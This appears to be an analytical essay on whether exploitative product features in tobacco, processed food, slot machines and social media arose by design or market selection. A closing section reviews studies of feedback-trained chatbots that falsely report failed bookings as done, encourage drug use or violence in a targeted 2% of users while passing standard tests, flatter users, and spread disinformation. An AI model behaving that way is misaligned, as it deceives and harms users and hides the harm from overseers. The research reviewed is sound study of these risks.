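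Online fraud, the original meaning of phishing, gives another reason the advantage may shrink. *A Profitless Endeavor* compares fraudsters to herders who overgraze a common pasture. They all draw on the same limited supply of victims, so returns fall until the average fraudster earns only about what he could make doing something else.

According to *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), a paper on how firms profit from consumers' mistakes, competition can eliminate firms' profits while low-quality products and distorted contracts remain on the market. In some settings, competition even makes consumers worse off, for example by giving firms a reason to make their offers more confusing. If every firm sells an exploitative product, each could lose customers by being the first to stop, even if none is earning more than usual.

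Telling customers about the trick may not help an honest firm either. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, call this the "curse of debiasing". Suppose a company sells printers below cost and makes its money on expensive ink. A competitor with an honestly priced printer could explain this to the company's customers. But if cheap ink is available elsewhere, customers who understand the scheme do best to buy the company's cheap printer and get their ink elsewhere, so the competitor has spent money informing them without gaining a sale.

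Gabaix and Laibson's model is about hidden prices, but something similar could happen with snacks. If a maker of plainer chips warns a customer that a rival's chips are hard to stop eating, he may buy a smaller bag of the rival's chips or no chips at all, and the firm that warned him gains nothing. An honest firm does better when its warning leads people to buy its own product, as a warning about a rival car's brakes might.

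### Which products fit the argument best

Competition is most likely to cause overshoot when a product appeals immediately, does its harm later, and has effects that are hard to trace. Immediate appeal helps a product sell when buyers compare it with its competitors. It also gives makers quick feedback, so they can copy this month's best seller.

Exploitation can be profitable even if every customer eventually notices the harm, provided they notice late enough. In the two-seller example, suppose nobody notices the harm until the eleventh visit, after which everyone leaves at once. The exploitative version earns $20.59 per customer, slightly more than the honest one. A seller who values early income over later income would gain even more from the delay.

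If the cause is also hard to trace, many customers may never find out. Someone who falls ill an hour after eating oysters will probably blame the restaurant, but someone who gains weight over ten years has eaten thousands of different meals and can't tell how much the cinnamon rolls contributed. High fees at the closing of a house sale are a plain and immediate cost, but Sunstein notes that most buyers meet them only after they have made their decision, when they can no longer bargain. People also buy houses too rarely for sellers to lose much repeat business.

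Cigarettes meet all three conditions. They satisfy a craving within minutes, the cancer comes decades later, and a smoker who falls ill can't prove what caused it. Scientists were already finding an association between smoking and lung cancer in the late 1940s, and the tobacco companies responded by finding other scientists to say that nothing had been proven. The companies knew about the association by then, so sellers can know that a product may be harmful even when the conditions that favor overshoot are present.

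A delay that hides a product's harm from customers can also hide it from the maker, who sees only that the product sells, so the maker's ignorance is easier to believe at first. But a maker can collect and compare data on millions of customers, which no customer can do alone. The longer a large firm studies its customers, the less plausible it is that the firm knows as little about the harm as they do.

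## What company records show about knowledge and intent

What a firm knew about its customers is sometimes a matter of record. Lawsuits have forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal pages, and people who designed food, slot machines and social media have described their work to reporters, researchers and courts. Three questions help in reading this evidence:

1. Timing: did anyone at the firm understand why a feature worked before the product succeeded, or only afterward?
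2. Dependence: would the feature have survived if nobody had understood it?
3. Response: once the firm knew of harm, did it keep the feature, and did it hide what it knew?

A product was deliberately designed to exploit a weakness in consumers if the firm understood that weakness first and built the product around it. Market selection better explains a feature's origin if the firm learned of its effect only later and the feature would have survived anyway. The firm's later conduct is a separate question, because a feature that began as an accident can become exploitation once the firm learns what it does.

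Records released through lawsuits are a selected sample because lawyers look for the worst passages, and any large archive contains some. If one message in 10,000 reads like an admission because the writer was joking or exaggerating, a search of five million messages will turn up about 500. Incriminating papers may also never reach an archive. *2000 Tobacco Industry Projects*, a list based on company documents, includes a milk chocolate-flavored British American Tobacco cigarette for France, the files on which had been destroyed by 1993. Industries that have faced fewer large lawsuits have released far less, so a shortage of admissions from them proves little.

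### How ammonia got into Marlboro

Until the early 1950s, American cigarettes contained only leaf tobacco. To save money, Philip Morris, then the country's smallest cigarette maker, began adding a filler made of stems, dust and broken leaves. The filler fell apart during processing, according to two former employees quoted in *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995). The company experimented with ammonia and found that one compound, diammonium phosphate, released pectins that glued the filler together.

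Ammonia also changes nicotine. Most of the nicotine in tobacco is bound up in salts, and ammonia frees some of it. Scientists told Freedman that smokers absorb free nicotine faster and feel a stronger effect. In water, the free share depends on acidity roughly as

free share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(8 − pH)).

In water, about 1% of nicotine is free at a pH of 6 and about 9% at a pH of 7. Smoke is more complicated, but this relationship explains how a cigarette could deliver a stronger dose without containing more nicotine.

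Stevenson and Proctor (2008), in *The secret and soul of Marlboro*, found that Philip Morris discovered that ammonia frees nicotine while analyzing the ammonia-treated filler already in its cigarettes. By the early 1960s the company was using ammonia for this purpose deliberately, which let it sell cigarettes with less tar or nicotine that still satisfied smokers. It is less certain how long the discovery took. The filler dates from the 1950s, but Philip Morris says it added diammonium phosphate only in the 1960s.

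Marlboro therefore had the feature before Philip Morris understood it, but most of the brand's success came later. Marlboro became the world's best-selling cigarette in 1972, according to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes*, about a decade after Philip Morris had learned what ammonia did. The feature came from a factory accident, but blind selection can't explain the years of growth after the company knew its effect.

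The clearest evidence on whether Philip Morris's use of ammonia depended on knowledge of nicotine comes from the 1970s, when the company began switching to a cheaper filler. It added ammonia-releasing chemicals to the new filler too, and data collected by its competitor Brown & Williamson indicate that nicotine delivery stayed the same. If ammonia had been useful only as glue, Philip Morris would have had no reason to keep nicotine delivery the same. However, it may have wanted to preserve the taste, which ammonia also affects. Philip Morris would probably have added ammonia to Marlboro even if it had known nothing about nicotine, but it is harder to say whether it would have kept using ammonia after changing the filler.

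### Rivals work out why Marlboro sold

Marlboro's competitors knew it sold well long before they knew why. In a secret paper quoted in *Special*, a page on an anti-smoking website, R.J. Reynolds staff wrote that the sales growth of rival brands, "especially Marlboro and Kool", had led the company to study their physical and chemical properties intensively. In the early 1980s, Brown & Williamson responded to Marlboro with a tobacco coating that combined ammonia with banana extract. Between 1987 and 1989, the company ran Project Adverb to find out what made Marlboro's smoke superior, and its researchers concluded that "controlled ammonia processing" was "the soul of Marlboro".

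Brown & Williamson then used its own version of the filler. An experimental cigarette made entirely of this filler passed 22% of its nicotine into the smoke, compared with 12% to 15% for ordinary tobacco. The company's 1991 handbook for tobacco blenders listed ammonia in the products of every major competitor except Liggett, the smallest.

Unlike the makers in the copying model, tobacco companies asked why the best-selling brand, Marlboro, sold so well, because its success had too many possible explanations. Philip Morris had relaunched it in 1954 in a red and white box, with advertising that included cowboys. The sugar in its blend rose from 9.5% before 1953 to 12.3% by the end of 1956. A rival that understood the cause could copy the chemistry without copying the advertising.

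The rivals may have overrated ammonia, though. Nobody sold two otherwise identical Marlboros, one with ammonia and one without, so nobody knows how much of the brand's growth came from nicotine and how much from advertising. The blenders' handbook also could not say whether Philip Morris had produced ammonia's effect on Marlboro's taste "by design or by accident."

### What the tobacco companies admitted

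Brown & Williamson's papers are better evidence of its own intentions than of Philip Morris's. In the handbook, its staff called ammonia an "impact booster" and explained how it frees nicotine. In a 1992 report on Marlboro, they listed free nicotine among the "key desirables" of ammonia, along with better flavor and less harsh smoke. But when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked about diammonium phosphate, the company's lawyers replied that the compound's main purpose was taste and that the increase in nicotine delivery was "an incidental effect".

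The lawyers were describing something like foresight, in which a maker expects an effect but doesn't plan on it. The handbook suggests exploitative intent, since blenders could learn from it how to produce the effect. The case for intent would be conclusive if "impact" simply meant addiction. FDA officials told Freedman that the word was a euphemism for the effects of nicotine, while the companies maintained that they were selling flavor and the feel of smoke in the mouth. A company can want both the nicotine effects and the flavor, and when a feature serves two purposes, the company can cite the more innocent one. Stevenson and Proctor argue that Philip Morris defended itself this way, by pointing to ammonia's many other uses.

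The companies worded some of their denials narrowly. Brown & Williamson told Freedman that ammonia does not increase the amount of nicotine a smoker absorbs, which leaves open whether it speeds absorption. Philip Morris denied only that it used ammonia in order to affect nicotine, which is a statement about purpose. The official smoking machine could not settle the matter because it measured total nicotine without distinguishing free from bound. Lorillard, however, denied the effect itself, reporting that diammonium phosphate had not increased nicotine transfer even in larger amounts than it used commercially. If Lorillard was right, its rivals were wrong about the chemistry, but they could still have intended to exploit a weakness.

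Besides their use of ammonia, the companies concealed flaws in the official tests, which Freedman reported they had long known about and exploited. Smokers of "light" cigarettes can inhale more deeply or cover the filter's ventilation holes, and so take in more smoke than the testing machine does. One Philip Morris document on the subject dates from 1974, decades before regulators moved to change the tests.

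Internal papers sometimes contradict a company's public position only in part. In 1994 Philip Morris told a federal advisory committee that whether a substance is addictive was largely a matter of opinion. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes company slides from 1995 in which scientists called nicotine "but one of the determinants of smoking behavior". They, too, doubted the FDA's view that nicotine alone explained smoking. But they thought that biological, psychological and social factors made quitting harder than just replacing nicotine, which gives little reason to think cigarettes less dangerous.

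### The bliss point

Food makers can find the most appealing recipe without knowing why it appeals. The psychologist Howard Moskowitz became known in the food industry for finding a product's "bliss point", the amount of an ingredient at which people like the product best. Tasters rate several versions of a product, and a computer fits a curve to their ratings.

As an invented example, suppose people rate five drinks on a nine-point scale:

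| Sugar | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

If *s* is the percentage of sugar, these ratings fit the curve

*R*(*s*) = 7 + 0.1(*s* − 10) − 0.1(*s* − 10)².

The curve peaks at 10.5%, a drink that nobody has tasted. With two ingredients, the curve becomes a surface, and the computer looks for its highest point. The arithmetic would be the same whether people liked sugar because of evolution or because of what they drank as children.

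In *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013), the journalist Michael Moss describes how Moskowitz tested 61 formulas in 3,904 tastings for a cherry and vanilla version of Dr Pepper. A company that copied the previous year's best seller might have needed years to try as many formulas. This is metric-guided selection with unusually good information, since the maker knows before the launch which formula would appeal most.

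The map shows what tasters like in a sample, not how much they will drink at home or whether it will be good for them. A company could also use it to make a healthier drink. In the example, cutting the sugar from 10.5% to 9.5% lowers the predicted rating by only 0.1, so a company with this curve can't honestly claim that slightly less sugar would ruin the drink. Moskowitz told Moss, "There's no moral issue for me."

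### Food brands owned by tobacco companies

Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds bought some of America's largest food companies in the 1980s, including General Foods, Kraft and Nabisco. If they applied methods for making cigarettes more addictive to food, their foods might differ from those of other companies.

In a 2023 study in the journal *Addiction*, Tera Fazzino and three colleagues used tobacco industry documents to identify the food brands these companies owned, then compared the brands' nutrients with those of other foods. They called a food hyper-palatable if it combined ingredients above certain thresholds, such as more than 25% of calories from fat and at least 0.30% sodium by weight. Between 1988 and 2001, tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely than others to be hyper-palatable through fat and sodium, and 80% more likely through carbohydrates and sodium. By 2018, hyper-palatable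 foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had ever owned the brand.

Fazzino and colleagues conclude that tobacco companies appear to have selectively spread hyper-palatable foods. But a company can end up with saltier and starchier brands by buying them as well as by reformulating them, and it may buy them only because they sell well. The later convergence is consistent with rivals copying the tobacco companies' recipes, but also with every company arriving at similar recipes by testing what appeals most. Recipes alone don't show what the owners knew. To find that out, researchers need dated company documents on why a recipe changed, like those that exist for Marlboro.

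### Whether food companies have made their intent explicit

In *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) argue that food companies deliberately engineer compulsive eating. Their subject is ultra-processed food, the most heavily manufactured class in the widely used Nova system. They write that "food industry documents make this intent explicit" and support the claim with two quotations.

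The phrase "turning consumer cravings into commercial wins" comes from an advertisement for a webinar run by the trade publication ConfectioneryNews. Food Industry Executive's *Sweetest Innovations 2025* (2025) lists the topics as sugar reduction, functional ingredients, and new flavors and textures. ConfectioneryNews' *Sweetest Innovations 2025* (2025) names a vice president of the chocolate maker Hershey among the speakers, so the event did involve a large company. But a publisher's advertisement for an event is not a company's account of how it designs food, and "cravings" here may mean little more than demand.

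The other is the remark that "for decades, indulgence has been the profit engine", from BakeryandSnacks' *The snackdown* (2025), an article about whether weight-loss drugs threaten snack sales. The remark is the reporter's own and concerns what sells, not how companies make it. The article also cites research in which households cut their spending on chips by 11% within six months of starting the drugs. That suggests that chip sales depend on an appetite the drugs reduce, which would be true whether chips became so appealing through design or market selection.

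Gearhardt and colleagues conclude from these quotations that the industry considers its profits dependent on "engineering reward dysfunction", but neither quotation supports that. Their article contains better evidence from an interview on the television program *60 Minutes*. Two flavorists at Givaudan, one of the world's largest flavor companies, explained that they wanted a burst of flavor that doesn't linger, because people eat more when it fades. When the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste, one answered, "That's a good word".

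The flavorists already understood the effect when they designed for it. They did not say that they expected anyone to be worse off, and the word "addictive" was the interviewer's. They also worked for a supplier, so the interview doesn't establish what the supplier's customers knew. But the plan they described depended on people continuing to eat as the flavor faded, which is much closer to exploitative intent than a slogan about cravings.

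The rest of the article's evidence is mostly about what the products do. Gearhardt and colleagues report that fat and refined carbohydrates together can raise dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, to 300% above its normal level, compared with 120% to 150% for fat alone. They add that whole foods rarely contain high concentrations of both. If the findings apply to people, many snacks may be superstimuli in the sense used for gulls and geese. But such a combination could come from deliberate engineering, fitted curves or decades of copying whichever snack sold best.

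### The dispute over food addiction

Researchers disagree about whether food can be addictive. Lustig (2025), in *The battle over "food addiction"*, describes a European group, NeuroFAST, that prefers the term "eating addiction" because it finds no evidence that any food ingredient other than caffeine causes substance addiction. Johannes Hebebrand, a member of the group, made a similar argument in a published debate with Gearhardt. She replied that the cause is the combination of refined ingredients and additives, not a single substance. Lustig sides with her and calls his own view somewhat biased.

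The choice between the terms "food addiction" and "eating addiction" doesn't settle who is to blame. Lustig thinks it does, with the industry culpable for food addiction and the consumer for eating addiction. But a company can knowingly exploit a pattern of behavior without selling a drug, and a food could contain an addictive ingredient that nobody had noticed.

Other critics object to the category of ultra-processed food. In *Weekend reading*, the nutritionist Marion Nestle (2026) lists letters to *The Lancet* about a series of papers on these foods. One letter is from David Ludwig, who considers the Nova system imprecise and ideological. Gearhardt and colleagues accept that the category is broad and that products such as almond milk may lack the combinations that worry them most. A flavorist's statement about fading flavors is therefore not evidence of intent behind everything else in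 the category.

In August 2026, Gearhardt and colleagues replied to a critique of their article. They agreed that improving people's diets should remain a central goal but said this doesn't conflict with tackling addictive engineering. Someone can accept that the two goals are compatible and still ask for better evidence that the engineers intended the addiction.

### Designers who followed the gambler

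Some people can't stop playing slot machines, even though the machines contain no drug. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). The heavy gamblers she interviewed often played less to win than to stay in what they called "the zone", a state in which they lost awareness of everything else.

Many designers told Schüll that they were responding to what players wanted. Regular players liked fast, uninterrupted games with frequent small wins, and the industry tracked how long people stayed at a machine, so games that kept players absorbed did well. Schüll calls this an "asymmetric collusion" because the industry and the players both want play to continue, but only the industry profits from it. Designers could improve these games by following players' responses, without a theory of compulsion. As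 designers came to know their heaviest players, following those players' wishes became harder to excuse.

The near miss has a different history. In a 1984 patent, Inge Telnaes described a slot machine in which a computer chose where each reel stopped. A reel can hold only so many symbols, which limits how rare, and therefore how large, a jackpot can be. The computer could make a symbol much rarer than it looked on the reel. Telnaes wrote that it was important for a machine to be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

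Suppose a reel has 22 stops, one of them a jackpot symbol, and the computer draws one of 64 numbers to choose where it stops. The jackpot symbol gets one number, and the blank spaces directly above and below it get five each. On each reel, the jackpot symbol lands just off the line ten times as often as on it. With three such reels, a player who counts the stops would put the chance of a jackpot at 1 in 10,648 (22³), but the actual chance is 1 in 262,144 (64³).

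Telnaes understood the misleading effect before his machines succeeded. Computer-controlled reels would probably have succeeded even if he hadn't, because they allowed bigger jackpots. Bigger jackpots didn't require extra near misses, so the near misses are harder to explain as a side effect, although a casino comparing machines by revenue might also have selected for them. In 1989 Nevada's regulators objected to another manufacturer's method of programming near misses, but they continued to allow computer-controlled reels that produced them.

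### Confessions about social media

The best-known admission of intent in social media came from Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said at a public event in 2017 that the company's early aim was to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. He said this meant giving users a small hit of dopamine whenever someone liked or commented on a post, which exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". He added that he and the other inventors "understood this consciously" and did it anyway.

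Parker's account is good evidence of the aim to capture attention, but weaker evidence of what anyone knew about a particular feature. Taken literally, it describes exploitative intent from the start. However, he was recalling events from more than ten years earlier and may have mixed periods together. He stopped being Facebook's president in 2005, and the Like button wasn't introduced until 2009. He also included the founder of Instagram, which didn't exist when he ran Facebook. In the same talk, he said he wasn't sure he had understood the consequences at the time.

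In 2006 Aza Raskin designed infinite scroll, which loads more material as the reader nears the bottom of a page, to spare people the annoyance of clicking for the next one. In 2018 he told the BBC that he hadn't set out to addict people and felt guilty about the result. He had come to think that people keep scrolling because the page gives them no moment to decide to stop.

Raskin, too, was speaking in hindsight, and by then he was campaigning against addictive technology. But his account is plausible, because a page that never ends is an obvious convenience. The feature could survive without his understanding its effects, and he couldn't withdraw it once he regretted it. He had expected an easier page, but platforms that measured longer sessions knew it kept people there and had a reason to keep it whatever he thought.

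### Meta's internal documents

Company documents written at the time are not distorted by hindsight. In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard a young woman's claim that YouTube and Meta's Instagram had harmed her as a child. Her lawyers showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. He testified that Meta had later moved away from such goals.

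The emails show which metric the company chose, but not whether anyone knew why a particular feature raised it. In an internal chat from the wider litigation, a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug, and a colleague replied that they were "basically pushers". The exchange suggests that some employees suspected compulsive use. But Meta has accused its opponents of cherry-picking quotations, and a chat between two employees can't establish what the company planned. Their messages could easily be among the 500 misleading ones in the earlier example. A dated research report that reached the managers responsible for a feature would be much stronger evidence.

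According to a filing by American school districts in a related federal case, Meta ran a study in 2020 in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project. The districts regard this as concealment, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. Meta's objection is reasonable, because participants who knew they had given up Facebook may have expected to feel better. But it is unclear whether Meta would have ended the study over the same flaw if they had felt worse.

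### Sorting the cases

The table applies the three questions to the main features. Each entry in the dependence column is a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, so it is less certain than the dates.

| Feature | When understanding came | Would it have survived without understanding? | What makers did once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia in Marlboro | After its first use, before most of the brand's growth | At first, as glue; later uncertain | Kept it and denied using it to affect nicotine |
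| Bliss-point recipes | Peak located before launch; cause often unknown | Yes | Little public evidence |
| Fast-fading flavors | Before | Possibly, if tests favored them | Flavorists described the aim openly |
| Near misses on slot machines | Before | Possibly, if casinos compared revenue | Kept them where the law allowed |
| Faster, smoother slot games | Largely through watching players | Yes | Kept them |
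| Infinite scroll | After, for its inventor | Yes | Inventor regretted it; platforms kept it |
| Engagement features at Meta | Disputed | Probably, through A/B tests | Kept many; concealment disputed |

Telnaes's reels and Givaudan's flavors are the best examples of design that started from an understanding of people, while infinite scroll is the best example of a feature that spread without that understanding. Philip Morris discovered Marlboro's chemistry by accident and then used it deliberately for decades, so Marlboro fits neither group.

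Understanding why a feature works can matter more for keeping it than for inventing it. A cigarette maker that kept copying its best seller without knowing why it sold could have switched to a cheaper filler in the 1970s, lost some of the nicotine's effect, and never learned why smokers were leaving. Philip Morris knew enough to add ammonia to its new filler to preserve that effect.

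## Whether AI optimizers would deepen overshoot without intent

An AI system that learns from customers' reactions might preserve or strengthen an effect like that of ammonia in Marlboro without anyone learning what it was. The argument that AI will deepen overshoot in this way has four premises:

1. AI makes new variants cheap.
2. It selects among variants by users' measured response.
3. That response departs from what is good for users.
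4. No person inspects what the winning variants exploit.

If all four premises hold, products will move further past the point where they benefit people most, even though nobody wants them to. The evidence is much better for the first two than for the other two.

### How a model learns from users' reactions

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict text. Its developers then train it further to give useful answers, often by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure, which is a loop:

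1. The developers give the model a prompt, and it writes responses.
2. A reward signal scores each response.
3. A training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The loop starts again with the adjusted model.

Scores can come from paid raters, from checks of whether an answer is correct, or from users when they press a thumbs-up button, keep talking or click an advertisement. Because users can react only to responses they see, developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their reactions. It can then score any number of responses that no user reads.

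Developers usually limit how far training can change the model. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that Meta trained to write advertisements. The training sought the highest average value of

predicted appeal − β × drift − α × length,

where drift measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and β and α set the size of the penalties. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

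Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers and is candid in the rest, and a score based on users' reactions rates flattery one point higher than candor. Ignoring length, the best trade-off between appeal and drift multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and the chatbot flatters in 45% of its answers. If the developers start another round from this model, flattery rises to 86%, and a third round takes it to 98%, even if nobody knows that the score favors flattery. The penalty is the same in each round, but it counts drift only from the latest version, which was also the flaw in the news app's satisfaction survey.

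### Judging variants without showing them to anyone

In the copying model, each extra copy speeds up the climb by less than the one before, and extra copies don't change where it stops. Making variants easier to produce therefore has a modest effect by itself. Testing variants is harder than producing them, since an A/B test needs a great many users to detect a small improvement. A reward model removes most of the need for those users.

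Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, was already using reward models this way in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied to it. The chatbot drafted several responses, four in the first experiments, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In the best tests, conversations were up to 70% longer than without the reward model, and retention over a month rose by more than 30%. Every tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

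The team openly chose engagement as its goal, assuming that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. It did not measure whether users were better off. A lonely user who can't bring himself to say goodnight counts as a success under this metric, just like one who is having fun. The team did use some judgment about what people like, since it trained the chatbot on novels after finding that ordinary dialogue made it bland. But it did not need a theory of why one reply kept a conversation going and another ended it.

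Meta trained its ad-writing model on click data. Advertisers on Facebook often run several wordings of one ad with the same picture and audience, so Meta could train its reward model on pairs of past ads that differed only in their text. In early 2024, about 35,000 American advertisers received suggestions from either the new model or an older one trained to imitate curated ads. Over ten weeks, the new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true gain could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers who had the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

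Researchers had to pool thousands of comparisons to detect the effect of a negative word in Upworthy's headlines. A reward model does this routinely, so it can pick up preferences too faint for any editor to notice. It stores them as numerical weights that nobody has to read.

The first two premises therefore describe products that already exist, although people still take part in the selection. An advertiser has to approve each of the model's suggestions before Facebook shows it. The model was also trained on only one batch of old data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. Their test did not measure purchases or whether people were glad they had clicked.

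### What a model learns when harm earns approval

Klenk warns that rewarding effective influence creates an incentive to abandon rational persuasion for something that works better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to do the same. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that almost never gave objectionable answers because of its earlier safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

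In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to omit the drawbacks of harmful choices when users asked for advice, and to agree with even extreme political opinions. These behaviors emerged within a few rounds of training, and larger models developed similar ones.

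Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and kept giving everyone else proper advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target them even without such hints.

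A chatbot can get more approval by tailoring its responses to different users. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98% approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 2%, so an A/B test between these two policies would favor the good advice. But a model that can distinguish the groups and give each what it approves of gets 100%, and the last two points come from the people it harms. Unlike a snack, which has one recipe for all its buyers, a chatbot can overshoot by a different amount for each user.

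Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The experiment does not establish that real users reward such answers. Williams and colleagues chose settings where harm would earn approval, and they call one of them unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people reacting this way would be enough, which is plausible but leaves open how many do. They did not use real users because repeated deployment would have been costly and perhaps unethical. Training the model on longer exchanges of up to ten steps did not make it noticeably more harmful, although they attribute this to unstable training.

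### Models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each message, and training favored the version most of them preferred. El and Zou did not design this audience to prefer harmful messages. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, while another AI model checked the messages for problems.

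The table gives results for a form of training that used the audience's comments as well as its choices.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
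| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in elections and encouraged harmful behavior more often on social media. Problems worsened in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material.

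Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. In a test of 1,024 products, for example, the number of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27. Only the rise in Qwen's disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is clearly too large to be chance. Apart from that rise, the best evidence is that all but one of the changes were for the worse, but the exception, a fall from about 80 posts to 57, was larger than most of the increases.

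El and Zou's summary also makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Qwen's results fit a trade-off even less well, because it misrepresented products more often after training but its sales barely improved. Those false claims look like a by-product of training, and they can't count as overshoot if they added no appeal.

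When real people were asked which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they also chose the trained Llama's more often, in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This partly answers the objection that simulated customers aren't people. But fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so nearly all of its advantage must have come from something other than misleading claims.

### When people prefer the answer that serves them worse

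The third premise needs evidence from real users, and the best evidence concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)*, people who had used a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict. Yet they rated its answers better than those of a less sycophantic AI, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be why users saw less reason to make peace. A company that selected for ratings or return visits would have kept the sycophantic version.

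In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. At the end, those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

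In a separate study by the same team, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of AI and chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the most popular: 54.6% chose it, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

These effects are small and mixed. The sycophantic AI did not reduce the time people spent with others, and they felt better after talking with it than after talking with the neutral one. In a further test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more. This is in some tension with the finding about repairing conflicts, though someone can decline to apologize without assigning more blame. Sycophancy may have harmed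 these users somewhat, but not so much that every user would be wrong to prefer it.

The researchers also instructed their AI systems to be sycophantic, so their experiments test whether users reward sycophancy at their own expense, not whether training on users' reactions produces it. The most prominent evidence on the effect of such training comes from a product.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

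In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)* reproduces the company's first statement, which admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

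In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), employees describe how the company chose a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH. Engineers made many candidates and A/B tested the ones with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

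OpenAI released HH anyway. The company says it had to weigh positive test results against the subjective impressions of a few experts, and that it made the wrong call. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

The two accounts differ on how much the company knew. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. On either account, the fourth premise fails here, at least in part. People inspected the winning variant and noticed something wrong, but the company gave their judgment less weight than the metric. OpenAI had also recently listed sycophancy as a behavior ChatGPT should avoid, so it knew of this weakness in users, even if nobody knew that the new reward signal had strengthened its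 effect.

Neither account suggests that OpenAI planned to profit from people's love of flattery. The launch was somewhere between neglect and foresight, depending on how the managers understood the testers' warning. Speaking about the general danger of training chatbots to keep people coming back, Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

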